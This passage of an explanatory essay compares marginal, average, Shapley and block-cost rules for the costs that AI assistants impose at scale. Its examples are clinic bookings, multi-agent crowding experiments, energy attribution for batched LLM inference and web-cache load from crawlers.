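This reply saves the advice, but it requires someone to decide first whose choices are still open, which the formula can't do. The same applies if Bob hasn't paid yet but certainly will. Defenders also argued that donors rarely face a single fixed choice, because other funders adjust each year to what those donors do. But a marginal estimate should already include those reactions.

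Sempere also argues that if everyone maximises their Shapley value per dollar, they will maximise the total good. Regan's Penelope is a counterexample. Her Shapley value in each group is an equal share, so she would leave the group of 40 that needs her for the group of 60 that doesn't, and 50 units of good would be lost.

Another of Sempere's examples involves overdetermined harm. Ten people each copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it. The first release does all the harm, 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual impact is zero, but the Shapley value assigns each of them a million units. That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility afterwards, but someone who knows that the other nine will release their copies would prevent no harm by holding back.

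A later post, *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. It warns that careless counterfactual reasoning can lead a group to claim too much credit and make worse decisions. Overclaiming is a problem when several charities report the same saved life and a donor adds up their figures. A donor choosing between charities can avoid it by following Regan's advice and comparing what would happen after each possible gift.

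### The three rules on the clinic's four curves

The table below applies the three rules to the clinic's 100 identical requests, with all figures in minutes. Each assistant knows that the other 99 requests will arrive and sends its own only if the request is worth more to its user than the charge.

| Curve | Marginal cost | Average cost | Shapley value | Rules that permit a request worth 0.5 | Rules that permit a request worth 1.5 |
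|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 1 | 1 | None | All three |
| Congestion | 1.99 | 1 | 1 | None | Average and Shapley |
| Threshold | 0 | 1 | 1 | Marginal | All three |
| Shared fixed cost | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | Marginal | All three |

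## One request, or a rule for every similar request

The comparison above assumes that each assistant decides about its own request while the other 99 stay fixed. This is reasonable for 100 patients at their own keyboards. But suppose 20 of the clinic's 100 requests come from copies of one model, each acting for a different user. The copies run the same program, so given similar appointments and instructions, a disposition that leads one to book will usually lead all 20 to book.

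No copy causes the others to act, so if one declined by chance, the other 19 would still book, and the difference would be the ordinary marginal cost. The model's developer, however, can add or remove all 20 requests together by changing the training or a written guideline. It is therefore unclear whether to judge the single booking or the disposition behind it. Parfit's sets consisted of acts that together do harm, whereas these 20 bookings form a group because they have a common source.

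### Block cost

The block cost of k similar requests is the cost that would vanish if none of them happened, divided by k:

[C(n) − C(n−k)]/k.

When k is 1, this is the marginal cost. When k equals n, it is C(n)/n, the average cost, because C(0) = 0. The table gives the block cost in minutes for the clinic's 100 requests.

| Curve | k = 1 | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
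| Congestion | 1.99 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Threshold | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared fixed cost | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

On the congestion curve, the formula simplifies to (200 − k)/100, so the saving per request falls steadily as the block grows. On the threshold curve, the block cost is zero for any k up to 19, jumps to 5 minutes at 20, and then falls as 100/k. With the shared fixed cost, the block cost stays at 0.1 until the block includes all of the day's requests, because someone must reconcile the records even for one request.

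A mistake about k therefore matters much more on some curves than on others. If a developer is unsure whether its model sends 10 or 30 of the clinic's requests, its estimate of the block cost would be 1.9 or 1.7 minutes under congestion, but zero or 3.3 minutes on the threshold curve.

The block cost also compares only two options, sending all k requests or none. Suppose all 100 requests come from one model and each booking is worth 1.5 minutes. On the threshold curve, the block cost is 1 minute per request, which favours sending all 100 for a net gain of 50 minutes. Making only 80 bookings would give a net gain of 120 minutes. Copies that can't communicate could get close to 120 minutes if each booked with a fixed probability. With a probability of 72 percent, the clinic would cross the threshold on about 3 percent of days, and the average net gain would be about 105 minutes.

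### Fifty agents and two roads

Experiments can test how similarly copies of a model behave. In a two-road game that Ezaki and colleagues published in September 2026, each road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on it, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute journey. Each of the 50 agents was a separate call to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. An agent knew its own routes and times from the previous five days but could not see the others' current choices. The researchers ran the game ten times under each of four public reports, with 60 rounds per run.

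| Public report | Typical journey, in minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The tip, with a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 |

Almost every agent changed roads each day without a report, and the crowd moved back and forth together. About 96 percent of agents used the same road and stayed there when they had the warning. Many of their explanations predicted that the others would switch, although a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its choice.

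The effect of switching depends on how many agents switch. Suppose 47 agents are on one road and 3 on the other. If one agent leaves the crowded road, the group saves about 138 minutes, half of it for that agent and half for the others. If 22 leave, the roads balance and the group saves about 1,549 minutes. If all 47 leave, everyone ends up on the other road and the group loses about 451 minutes. When the researchers replaced the warning with yesterday's travel times, between 96 and 100 percent of the agents in the next round chose the road that had been nearly empty.

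People playing the same game spread out much better. Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, whether they received the travel times or the tip with the warning. Some people nearly always followed the tip and others nearly always avoided it, so their habits offset one another.

In mixed groups of 20, having more agents shifted the delay from people to agents. With 5 agents, agents and people both averaged about 61 minutes. With 10, the agents averaged 67 and the people 57. With 15, the agents averaged 80 and the people 44, as mentioned earlier, because the people had learned to take the road that the agents avoided.

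The severity of the crowding varied by model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, its average under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even when they received the tip alone. Every prompt also included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged agents to outguess one another.

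### Crowded and idle at the same time

Copies that crowd into one place can leave capacity unused in another. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. The larger server had failed and then recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. In one test, agents that weren't told the server could recover never tried it in 1,152 decisions.

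In another test, nine jobs remained, and the agents saw a record of a successful request to the recovered server. The recovered server could process six jobs in the last round and the smaller server could process two, so the group could finish eight. With Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose the recovered server in each of 24 trials. They finished six jobs and left the smaller server idle, although a single agent choosing it would certainly have succeeded.

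Because the agents had identical prompts, each chose independently with the same probabilities. Without coordinating, such agents do best by choosing the larger server about 74 percent of the time, which finishes 7.4 jobs on average. None of the five models tested averaged that many after seeing the record. Four finished about six, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which favoured the smaller server, finished 4.9.

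Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each prompt without explaining its purpose. When the nine agents had different numbers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol finished 7.25 jobs on average, up from 6 without a number. When all nine had the same number, it averaged 5.1, because the whole group sometimes moved to the smaller server. Different numbers helped Gemini too, but Haiku still sent every job to the larger server.

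Haiku did spread out, and finished about 7.5 jobs, when the instructions sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to the smaller server and the rest to the larger one. A looser rule that directed only the agents with low numbers made GPT-6 Luna perform worse, because many of the other agents also chose the smaller server. For the clinic, this suggests that copies of an assistant could decide which hour to try first by using a detail that differs between users, such as a random number attached to each account.

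Crowding was harmless when the chosen server had room. The loss disappeared for both Haiku and Luna when there were six jobs instead of nine, or when there was a second round to retry.

Two other studies from 2026 tested agents that share a fixed supply. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit when only one or two were available. Demand exceeded supply in 72.5 percent of rounds with larger models and 53.8 percent with smaller ones, though the two sets of runs also differed in other ways. If the agents had requested at random, with a probability matched to the supply, demand would have exceeded supply in about 26 percent of rounds with three agents and one unit, and in 31 percent with four agents and two units.

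The scoring explains part of this gap, because an agent gained a point for staying out of an overloaded round. If three agents shared one unit and each randomised to maximise its own score, they would settle on requesting it half the time and would overload the supply in half the rounds. The smaller models' result is therefore close to what self-interest could produce even if the agents had no tendency to choose alike.

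In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) used seven agents built on much smaller and older models, with a capacity of one to six. Using different models and letting them learn from results increased overload when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and reduced it when capacity was higher. Johnson compared the results with a calculated baseline of independent coin flips whose odds matched the capacity. A real device could copy that baseline only if it knew both the capacity and the number of agents.

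Johnson's explanation depends on the size of the groups that act together. If all seven agents act together, the variance of demand can grow in proportion to 7², or 49. If they split into groups of three, three and one, the figure is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. Under scarcity, identical models that learned from results did worst because they could all act together.

### "What if everyone did that?"

People often judge an act by imagining what would happen if everyone did it. Psychologists call this universalisation, and the idea is central to Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied when people reason this way.

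Taken literally, the test absurdly implies that it is wrong to become a dentist, because society would collapse if everyone did. Levine and colleagues therefore ask instead what would happen if everyone felt free to do the act. Most people would still not become dentists. The answer depends on the number of "interested parties", meaning people who would act if they felt free to. The act fails the test if things would go worse with all of them acting than with none.

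For the clinic, this amounts to applying the average rule at a hypothetical volume. If m people would like to book and each booking is worth v minutes, the test permits booking when m × v is at least C(m), that is, when v is at least C(m)/m. Suppose 200 people would like to book online but only one will. Under congestion, that booking takes 0.6 seconds of other people's time. If it is worth 1.5 minutes, it still fails the test, because the average at 200 bookings is 2 minutes per booking.

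Levine and colleagues tested two versions of a case like this. Twenty people fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch more. Up to two people can use it harmlessly, but if more than seven do, the fish will disappear. In both versions, John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will, so his use does no harm. When the others had no interest in the hook, 76 percent of participants thought his use acceptable, but only 44 percent did when the others wanted to use it and held back to protect the fish.

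A second experiment tested whether participants were inferring a local rule from the neighbours' restraint. All the neighbours wanted the hook but kept to traditional methods out of personal commitment. When the fish would not suffer however many people used the hook, 93 percent of participants found John's use acceptable, compared with 51 percent when the fish would suffer if enough people used it. Participants' judgments therefore depended on the harm that widespread use would do, and not only on what the neighbours did.

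Many people don't reason this way, even in cases designed to prompt it. When the researchers varied the number of interested parties for each participant, 55 percent always approved of John's act and 18 percent never did. The other 27 percent changed their judgment, mostly once there were enough interested parties to cause harm.

John's decision has no connection to the neighbours' decisions, so the scenario in which everyone uses the hook is purely hypothetical. But when copies of a model receive similar requests, many of them will act alike, so asking what happens if they all do is partly a forecast. The block cost includes only the requests that the same disposition would settle, whereas universalisation includes everyone who would like to act.

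### What developers tell their models

Anthropic uses a version of this reasoning in its January 2026 constitution. Because many people with different needs send Claude messages, the company considers Claude's decisions about how to respond "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests imagining that 1,000 users have sent the same message. If they ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, most are probably curious or concerned about safety, so Claude should tell them. Other tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million would misuse its help.

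In the chemicals example, thinking about a policy leads to the same decision as thinking about one reply. If one sender in 1,000 would do harm, answering all 1,000 produces 1,000 benefits and one harm, and a single answer produces one benefit and, on average, a thousandth of that harm. The exercise averages over the people who might be asking, and the expected harm per reply stays the same however many replies there are, as on the proportional curve.

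The two approaches give different results when replies interact. One example Anthropic gives is a user who splits a harmful task into parts that each look innocent. Another is Claude promoting its own views, which Anthropic wants it to be careful about because it talks to so many people that small nudges could have an outsized effect on society.

OpenAI also treats scale as a reason for rules. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, notes that systems used by hundreds of millions of people carry risks of harm, and includes rules to minimise them. One such rule determines many replies at once. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* asks agents to control real-world side effects carefully when they fill in the details of a task. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation, and added guidance on side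 effects, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). But a general instruction to control side effects does not specify whether to measure them for one booking or for all similar bookings.

### When refused users go elsewhere

A refusal removes a request only if the user gives up. If a fraction s of refused users send the same request through another provider, the saving per refusal is

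[C(n) − C(n − (1−s)k)]/k.

Suppose half of the refused users at the clinic switch to another assistant. On the threshold curve, refusing 20 requests then removes only 10, which saves callers no time. Ten users lose their bookings, and another ten waste time switching assistants. The model would have to refuse 40 requests to bring the total down to 80, and each refusal would save 2.5 minutes instead of 5.

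Substitution matters less on the proportional curve. It halves both the time saved and the number of users who go without a booking, so the balance between them stays the same, apart from the trouble of switching. Substitution can also make things worse, because a patient whose assistant refuses may phone the clinic and join the queue that the refusal was meant to shorten.

Other providers' models may refuse as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. It also found that the errors of larger, more accurate models were highly correlated even across providers. If models agree to a similar extent about which bookings to refuse, fewer users refused by one company's model will find a substitute at another. Shared wrong answers are only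 indirect evidence of shared refusals, though, because companies can deliberately choose different refusal policies.

### What one conversation cannot reveal

To use the block cost, an assistant has to know k, but it sees only its own user's request and can't count the other users who have asked the same model to book at the same clinic that day. People who universalise face a similar difficulty. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) points out that the method takes effort and a lot of information.

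One disposition covers many clinics, so it is also unclear which requests count as similar. Suppose a model sends a fifth of the requests at each of three clinics, which receive 60, 100 and 130 requests a day and each have the threshold of 81. If the model refuses all of its requests, it turns away 12, 20 and 26 users. Only the middle clinic benefits, because the first was never over the threshold and the third still receives 104 requests. The 58 refusals save 100 minutes, or about 1.7 minutes per refusal. Refusing only at the middle clinic would save the same 100 minutes with 20 refusals, but the model would need to recognise that clinic.

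A provider can estimate k better. Anthropic says it issues more specific guidelines partly because it can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal. But a provider sees only its own traffic, while the clinic sees the total. Reid and colleagues expect controls on agents in open environments to depend increasingly on shared frameworks and public infrastructure. A clinic that published its expected load would be a simple example.

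A rule based on a poor estimate can waste capacity. If all 100 requests come from one model and every copy refuses, callers lose no time, but users forgo 120 minutes of benefit even though the clinic's staff could have handled 80 bookings without delaying anyone. The same could happen if every copy avoided a clinic because it had been busy the day before, much as the agents ignored the server that had recovered.

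Postponing some requests may be better than refusing them. If the clinic expects only 40 requests the next day, each of the 100 copies could postpone its request until then with a probability of 28 percent. About 28 users would book a day later, and the clinic would stay below its threshold about 97 percent of the time on the first day and almost always on the second.

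## One model query: splitting the energy of a shared batch

An assistant has to query a language model, often several times, before it can book, search or write anything. The provider pays for the electricity, so the external cost is mainly the pollution from generating it and the strain on the grid, which both grow with the energy used. But a query normally shares a processor with other people's queries, and the energy attributable to it depends on how many there are.

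### How a server handles a batch

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. A server holds them in the memory of one or more GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. To answer a request, the GPUs process the prompt and store the intermediate results in a cache. They then generate the answer one token at a time, reading from the cache at each step.

At every step, the GPU reads the model's weights from memory once for the whole batch. The rest of the work is separate for each request, because each has its own tokens to process and its own cache to read. Under static batching, all the requests start together and each leaves when its answer is complete. Under continuous batching, new requests can join between steps.

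Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, measured both kinds of energy and proposed a way of dividing them, which they call StepSplit. Their main test model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. With prompts of 512 tokens, one step of generating output took 2.66 joules for a single request and 9.15 joules for 256. (A watt-hour is 3,600 joules.) The energy rose in nearly a straight line, so a step with m requests takes about

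E(m) = 2.63 + 0.025m joules.

Most of the 2.63 joules is used to read the weights. Across models with 7 to 72 billion weights, the shared energy per gigabyte of weights was nearly constant on each type of GPU. A typical step took 6.70 milliseconds, and the fitted curve implies 6.68 milliseconds with no tokens to process.

This is the clinic's shared fixed cost curve again. In the table, the figures for 8 and 32 requests come from the straight line.

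| Requests in the step | Total energy, in joules | Average per request | Marginal, for one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| 8 | 2.84 | 0.355 | 0.025 |
| 32 | 3.45 | 0.108 | 0.025 |
| 256 | 9.15 | 0.036 | 0.025 |

A lone request has a marginal energy of 2.66 joules because the step would not happen without it. With even one other request in the batch, the marginal energy falls to about a hundredth of that. The average energy per request falls more slowly, and is 14 times the marginal energy with 8 requests and 1.4 times with 256. The choice of rule therefore matters most on a lightly loaded server.

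Average attribution can also mislead an assistant about when to send a query. Moving a query from a server with 8 requests to one with 256 would cut its average share of the energy by nine tenths, but the query would add 0.025 joules per step on either server.

### Measuring every combination

Real requests have prompts and answers of very different lengths, so their Shapley values can differ from the average. Calculating exact Shapley values requires knowing how much energy each possible group of requests would use, so for a batch of 8, Luo and colleagues ran all 255 non-empty combinations on the GPU. For larger batches, they sampled random orders of arrival. The study took 529,513 runs on seven models and three generations of GPU.

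They compared these values with bills based on tokens, the usual unit for pricing queries. To imitate commercial prices, they counted one output token as five input tokens. The table shows three of the eight requests in a static batch that used 1,324 joules in total.

| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Token bill, in joules | Shapley value, in joules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | 4,157 | 124 | 356.3 | 126.8 |
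| Long answer | 987 | 413 | 227.6 | 356.8 |
| Short exchange | 120 | 14 | 14.2 | 7.6 |

The token bill assigns the long prompt almost three times its Shapley value and the long answer less than two-thirds of its Shapley value. The server can process all 4,157 prompt tokens in one step, reading the weights once. A 413-token answer needs 413 steps, and other requests share the energy of each step only while they are still running.

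Luo and colleagues measured the overall error by adding up the absolute differences between the bills and the Shapley values, then dividing by the batch's total energy. For this batch, the error was 45.4 percent. Because total overcharges equal total undercharges, the token bills assigned half of that, about 23 percent of the energy, to the wrong requests.

The same group had found errors of this size a few months earlier. *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method of re-running every combination, which it called JouleShare. The researchers tested 80 groups of 8 requests on four models. The token rule, counting input and output tokens equally, had an average error of 44.0 percent under static batching and 45.8 percent under continuous batching. The error was much smaller for ordinary chat, where requests resemble each other,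 and exceeded 90 percent for some artificial mixtures of short and long requests. In the worst case, the rule assigned 2,527.6 joules to a request with 8,254 input tokens, whose Shapley value was 974.6 joules.

Choosing better energy rates per token doesn't solve the problem. JouleShare fitted separate rates for input and output tokens to the total energy of each batch, and the average error under static batching was still 36.7 percent. Running eight requests together used 77 percent less energy than running them separately, and a rate per token can't show how much of that saving depended on each request.

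### Own energy plus an equal part of each step

StepSplit avoids the 255 runs by using a formula. If request i has its own energy eᵢ, and each step has shared energy a, then its Shapley value is

φᵢ = eᵢ + the sum of a/mₖ over every step k that includes request i,

where mₖ is the number of requests in that step. The formula follows from the axioms, which allow each step to be treated as a separate cost and give equal parts to the requests that need it. Under static batching, the longest answer sets the number of steps, just as the largest aircraft sets the size of a runway, and the calculation is the same as for landing fees.

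The batch of eight ran for 413 steps, and shared energy made up 83.7 percent of the total, or about 2.68 joules per step. The long prompt was in the batch for the first 124 steps, alongside seven other requests at first and four by the end. Its equal shares of the energy in those steps add up to the shared energy of about 19 steps, or 52 joules. The other 75 joules of its Shapley value are its own energy. The long answer has only about 32 joules of its own energy, but it ran for all 413 steps, the last 14 alone, and its shares add up to the shared energy of 121 steps, or 324 joules.

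The marginal rule gives a very different result. Without the long prompt, all 413 steps would still have happened, so its marginal energy is only its own 75 joules. Without the long answer, the batch would have finished 14 steps sooner, when the second-longest answer ended, and used 38 joules less shared energy. Adding the long answer's own energy brings its marginal energy to 70 joules. The two requests have almost the same marginal energy, although one has nearly three times the Shapley value of the other. The marginal energy of all eight requests adds up to about 253 joules, less than a fifth of what the batch used.

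In static batches of 8 to 256 requests, StepSplit's error was between 0.4 and 4.3 percent, compared with 13.4 to 61.3 percent for token bills. A provider must calibrate StepSplit once for each combination of model and GPUs, which took less than 18 minutes.

Energy is harder to split under continuous batching, because removing one request changes when the others run. A long prompt can hold up a batch while new requests accumulate. Those requests then run together and share more of their steps, so the prompt delays other users but saves some energy. StepSplit estimates such effects by replaying the server's scheduling decisions on an ordinary processor, without running the model again. Its error was 0.5 to 6.4 percent, compared with 20.6 to 71.7 percent for bills based on token counts.

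The straight line is also less accurate for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Different requests may need different groups of weights, called experts, so the shared energy grows with the batch. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the shared energy rose from 1.3 joules per step with one request to 2.4 with eight. An extra request on a lightly loaded server therefore adds more energy than its own calculations use. StepSplit can divide the energy of reading each expert equally among the requests that use it.

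### The same request in a larger batch

A request's Shapley value can fall substantially even if the request doesn't change. Luo and colleagues ran the same 32 requests in a batch of 32 and then in larger batches. In a batch of 256, the requests' Shapley values were between 29 and 86 percent of the original figures. Requests with long answers had the largest falls, because most of their energy was shared. The token rule reduced the energy assigned to each request to 43 percent of the original figure, because under that rule only the average energy per token had changed.

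In another comparison, the shared energy per request fell from 70.6 joules in a batch of 16 to 5.4 in a batch of 256, while the average for a request's own energy stayed between 16.9 and 20.5 joules. In *FaasMeter*, Rehman, Fuerst and Sharma (2024) found a similar pattern in cloud computing. When they ran 1, 4 and 8 copies of the same small program at once, the energy per run fell as the number of copies rose.

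The Shapley value is awkward as a price because it depends on the rest of the batch, which neither the user nor the assistant knows in advance. Luo and colleagues suggest that a provider could quote a price beforehand and afterwards use the Shapley value to settle the bill or report the energy. An assistant deciding whether to send the query would still need a forecast.

### Who pays for idle power

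A GPU with a model loaded draws power even when it has no work. StepSplit counts this idle power for as long as the GPU is serving requests, and idle power made up 24.4 to 46.2 percent of the energy in the experiments. JouleShare subtracts it, on the grounds that the GPU would draw it whichever requests were running. The Shapley values in the two studies are therefore shares of different totals.

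Suppose an idle GPU draws 100 watts. Over a step of 6.7 milliseconds, that is 0.67 joules, so a lone request would be assigned 2.66 joules with idle power and 1.99 without it. A second request hardly lengthens the step, so subtracting idle power makes little difference to the 0.025 joules that request adds. The subtraction mainly reduces the shared energy, which brings the average energy per request closer to the marginal energy.

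If the GPU will stay on all day regardless, one more query does not change its idle power, so subtracting that power, as JouleShare does, is right for deciding whether to send the query. Over a longer period, idle power depends on demand, because an operator with fewer customers would run fewer GPUs. A provider that wants to recover its whole electricity bill has to charge customers for idle power in some way. Neither study assigns anyone the energy a GPU uses while it has no requests.

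*GreenPassport* (Lu, 2026) proposes a standard carbon record for individual queries, with the attribution rule as a required field. The default rule subtracts idle power and divides the rest according to processing time and memory use. Lu also accepts division in proportion to output tokens or GPU time, as well as marginal and Shapley-style rules, but notes that they can give different results for the same measurements. The long prompt above, for example, is assigned 75, 127 or 356 joules depending on the rule. Lu warns that marginal attribution can be unstable at low load, as it is when a second request arrives at a server handling only one.

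Websites could report such figures automatically. In *Measure Once, Model Everywhere*, Hoffmann and Majuntke (2026) built a server extension that attaches an energy estimate to each reply, so that programs can consider it before retrying a request or sending several together. They also ask providers to disclose whether they have subtracted idle power. They want to show the marginal energy use of each interaction, but their basic measurements are averages, calculated by dividing a machine's total energy by the number of requests. An assistant that treated such an average as marginal could greatly overestimate the energy it would save by not sending a request.

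### What 0.24 watt-hours includes

The best-known figures for commercial models are averages too. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, reported that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, or 864 joules. The figure has four parts:

| Part | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 |
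| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for use | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | 0.02 |

The figure leaves out training, users' own devices and the networks outside Google's data centres. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the active chips in the most efficient data centres, it fell to 0.10.

Google calculated this median from averages, without measuring the energy of each prompt. For each model behind the assistant, it divided total energy by the number of prompts. It then ranked the models by this average and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. This method assigns the same energy to a one-line question and a long document if the same model handles both.

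Google still used the May 2025 figure on its sustainability site in 2026, with a note that the energy per prompt may change. OpenAI has given 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query without explaining what that includes. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) estimates a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large models, rising to 3.91 when the model produces 15 times as much text. Laboratory benchmarks also use the average rule. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measures the energy of a server at a steady full load and divides it by the number of tokens the server generates.

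The newest comparison, *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, November 2026), models the energy use of six kinds of task and shows why a typical figure is a poor guide to the total. In the model, the median request took 0.297 watt-hours, close to the companies' figures, but the mean was 0.797 because the top tenth of requests used 58 percent of the energy. General chat averaged 0.26 watt-hours and deep problem solving 5.46.

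A university that multiplied its number of prompts by the median would therefore underestimate its energy use. It would also miss the extra queries an assistant makes while planning, searching or using tools. Garland and Heneghan estimate that present-day use takes about 3.4 times as much energy as this calculation gives. For a single booking, the number of queries and the length of the model's reasoning may matter more than the choice between 0.24 and 0.34.

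Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, updated in September 2026, takes a step in this direction by estimating energy for whole chat sessions and agent tasks. It also includes emissions from making the hardware and building the data centre. Training is a fixed cost that one more query does not change, whereas an equal share of it would raise the energy of a typical ChatGPT prompt from 0.3 to about 0.5 watt-hours, by the rough estimate of Masley, in *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?*

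### When one query needs another chip

The marginal energy of a query is 0.025 joules per step only if the GPU has room for another request. Suppose the operator allows up to 256 requests on each GPU and starts another GPU only when the first is full. If every number of other requests is equally likely, a query has a 1 in 256 chance of needing a new GPU, which would add 2.63 joules of shared energy to each step. The expected marginal energy is then 0.025 + 2.63/256, or 0.036 joules per step, the same as the average on a full GPU. Kagan makes the same argument about chickens, with a crate in place of the batch.

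For a large service that adjusts the number of working GPUs to demand, the average on a full GPU is therefore a better estimate than 0.025 joules. The same is true of a rule that affects many queries. If a developer halved the traffic on two full GPUs, each remaining query would still share its steps with 127 others, and the energy saved per step would be 0.025 joules for each query removed. If the operator then moved the remaining queries onto one GPU and switched the other off, the saving would rise to 0.036 joules.

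The threshold for buying hardware is larger. Garland and Heneghan's model adds GPUs in blocks of eight, and some large models need 32 to run at all. Suppose an operator buys a new server for every 10,000 extra queries in the busiest hour of the day, averaged over a year. One query in that hour raises the yearly average by 1/365, so its chance of triggering a purchase is about 1 in 3.65 million. If it does trigger one, it is responsible for the whole server. Queries at quieter times don't trigger purchases.

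An average does not show this difference. Google's figure includes 0.02 watt-hours per prompt for idle machines. If those machines existed only to handle the busiest hour, and a twelfth of the day's prompts arrived then, each of those prompts would have an expected effect of 0.24 watt-hours on idle energy alone, as much as Google's figure for the whole prompt. The other prompts would have no effect on idle energy. Google also keeps spare machines in case others fail, so the actual difference would be smaller. But an assistant with a long task that can wait until the evening may save more energy by avoiding the peak than the published average suggests.

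Power stations and grid connections come in even larger blocks. Companies plan them years ahead from forecasts, so nobody can calculate with much confidence the chance that one query triggers the building of another. But as with the chickens, that chance can't be zero for every query if large increases in demand lead companies to build more.

Masley responds to the objection that each prompt shares responsibility for the data-centre boom by arguing that other activities have infrastructure too. A fair comparison between a prompt and a few seconds of television would include the networks and studios behind the television, and Masley suspects that the two infrastructure shares would roughly cancel out. Counting infrastructure on both sides is reasonable, but this comparison uses average shares. AI capacity is growing quickly, so an extra prompt may be more likely than an extra viewer to bring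 forward new construction, even if their shares of existing infrastructure are similar.

For one ordinary query, these differences are too small to matter much. Google's data centres drew on grids that emitted an average of 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2024, or 94 after crediting the company's purchases of clean energy. At 345 grams, a prompt that uses 0.24 watt-hours causes 0.08 grams of emissions. If a tonne does $200 of damage, the prompt does less than two thousandths of a cent of damage. Even if the damage were ten times higher, the query would be worth sending for almost any benefit to the user.

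The choice of rule matters more for long tasks. On the same assumptions, a thousand queries that need deep problem solving, at 5.46 watt-hours each, would cause about 38 cents of climate damage. If the marginal cost were a third of the average, the marginal rule would attribute only about 13 cents to the task. If the task were worth 25 cents to the user, an assistant would do it under the marginal rule and decline it under the average rule.

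## One crawl or fare search: loading someone else's server

An assistant that researches a question or plans a trip also fetches pages and prices from other organisations' servers. Those organisations pay for the equipment, and other visitors may wait longer. The cost of a fetch depends heavily on whether someone else has recently requested the same thing.

### Why two similar fetches can differ in cost

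A cache is a store of ready-made copies. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has two main data centres and five caching centres (Petrillo and Müller, *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*). When a reader requests an article, the nearest centre sends its stored copy if it has one, which engineers call a hit. Otherwise the request is a miss and goes to a main data centre, which looks up the page and sends it back, and the caching centre keeps a copy for the next reader (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). The assistant receives the same page on a hit or a miss.

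Suppose a cache hit costs the site 1 unit and a miss costs 20. If 1,000 people request a popular article while one cached copy lasts, the first request is a miss and the rest are hits, so the total is 1,019 units. The extra 19 units for the miss are a shared fixed cost. The average cost is about 1.02 units per request, but removing any one request saves only 1 unit, because if the first reader stays away, the second causes the miss instead. An obscure page that only one person requests has an average and marginal cost of 20 units.

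Dividing the cost of both pages among all 1,001 requests gives 1.04 units each, which is about right for the popular article but far too low for the obscure page. The Shapley value is 1.02 units for a request to the popular article and 20 for the request to the obscure page, because additivity keeps the two pages' costs separate.

Most pages fall between these extremes. Suppose a copy expires after a fixed time T and requests for the page arrive at random, at an average rate of λ. After each miss, an average of λT requests find the copy, so the average number of misses per request is 1/(1 + λT). The page then has λ/(1 + λT) misses per unit of time. The derivative of this rate with respect to λ, 1/(1 + λT)², is the expected number of misses that one more request adds.

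| Average requests during a copy's life (λT) | Misses per request, on average | Misses that one more request adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The marginal figure is lower because a request that misses the cache also leaves a fresh copy there, which may save a later reader from a miss. But popularity doesn't always reduce the server work per request. When Pope Leo XIV was elected in May 2025, readers rushed to an article that editors kept updating, and each update made the cached copies obsolete.

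A crawler, a program that reads many pages automatically, can also make other people's requests more work for the server. Many caches make room for new pages by discarding the copy that has gone longest without a request. A crawler that reads thousands of obscure pages can therefore push out the ones that readers want. The cache misses that result when readers request those pages are part of the crawl's marginal cost.

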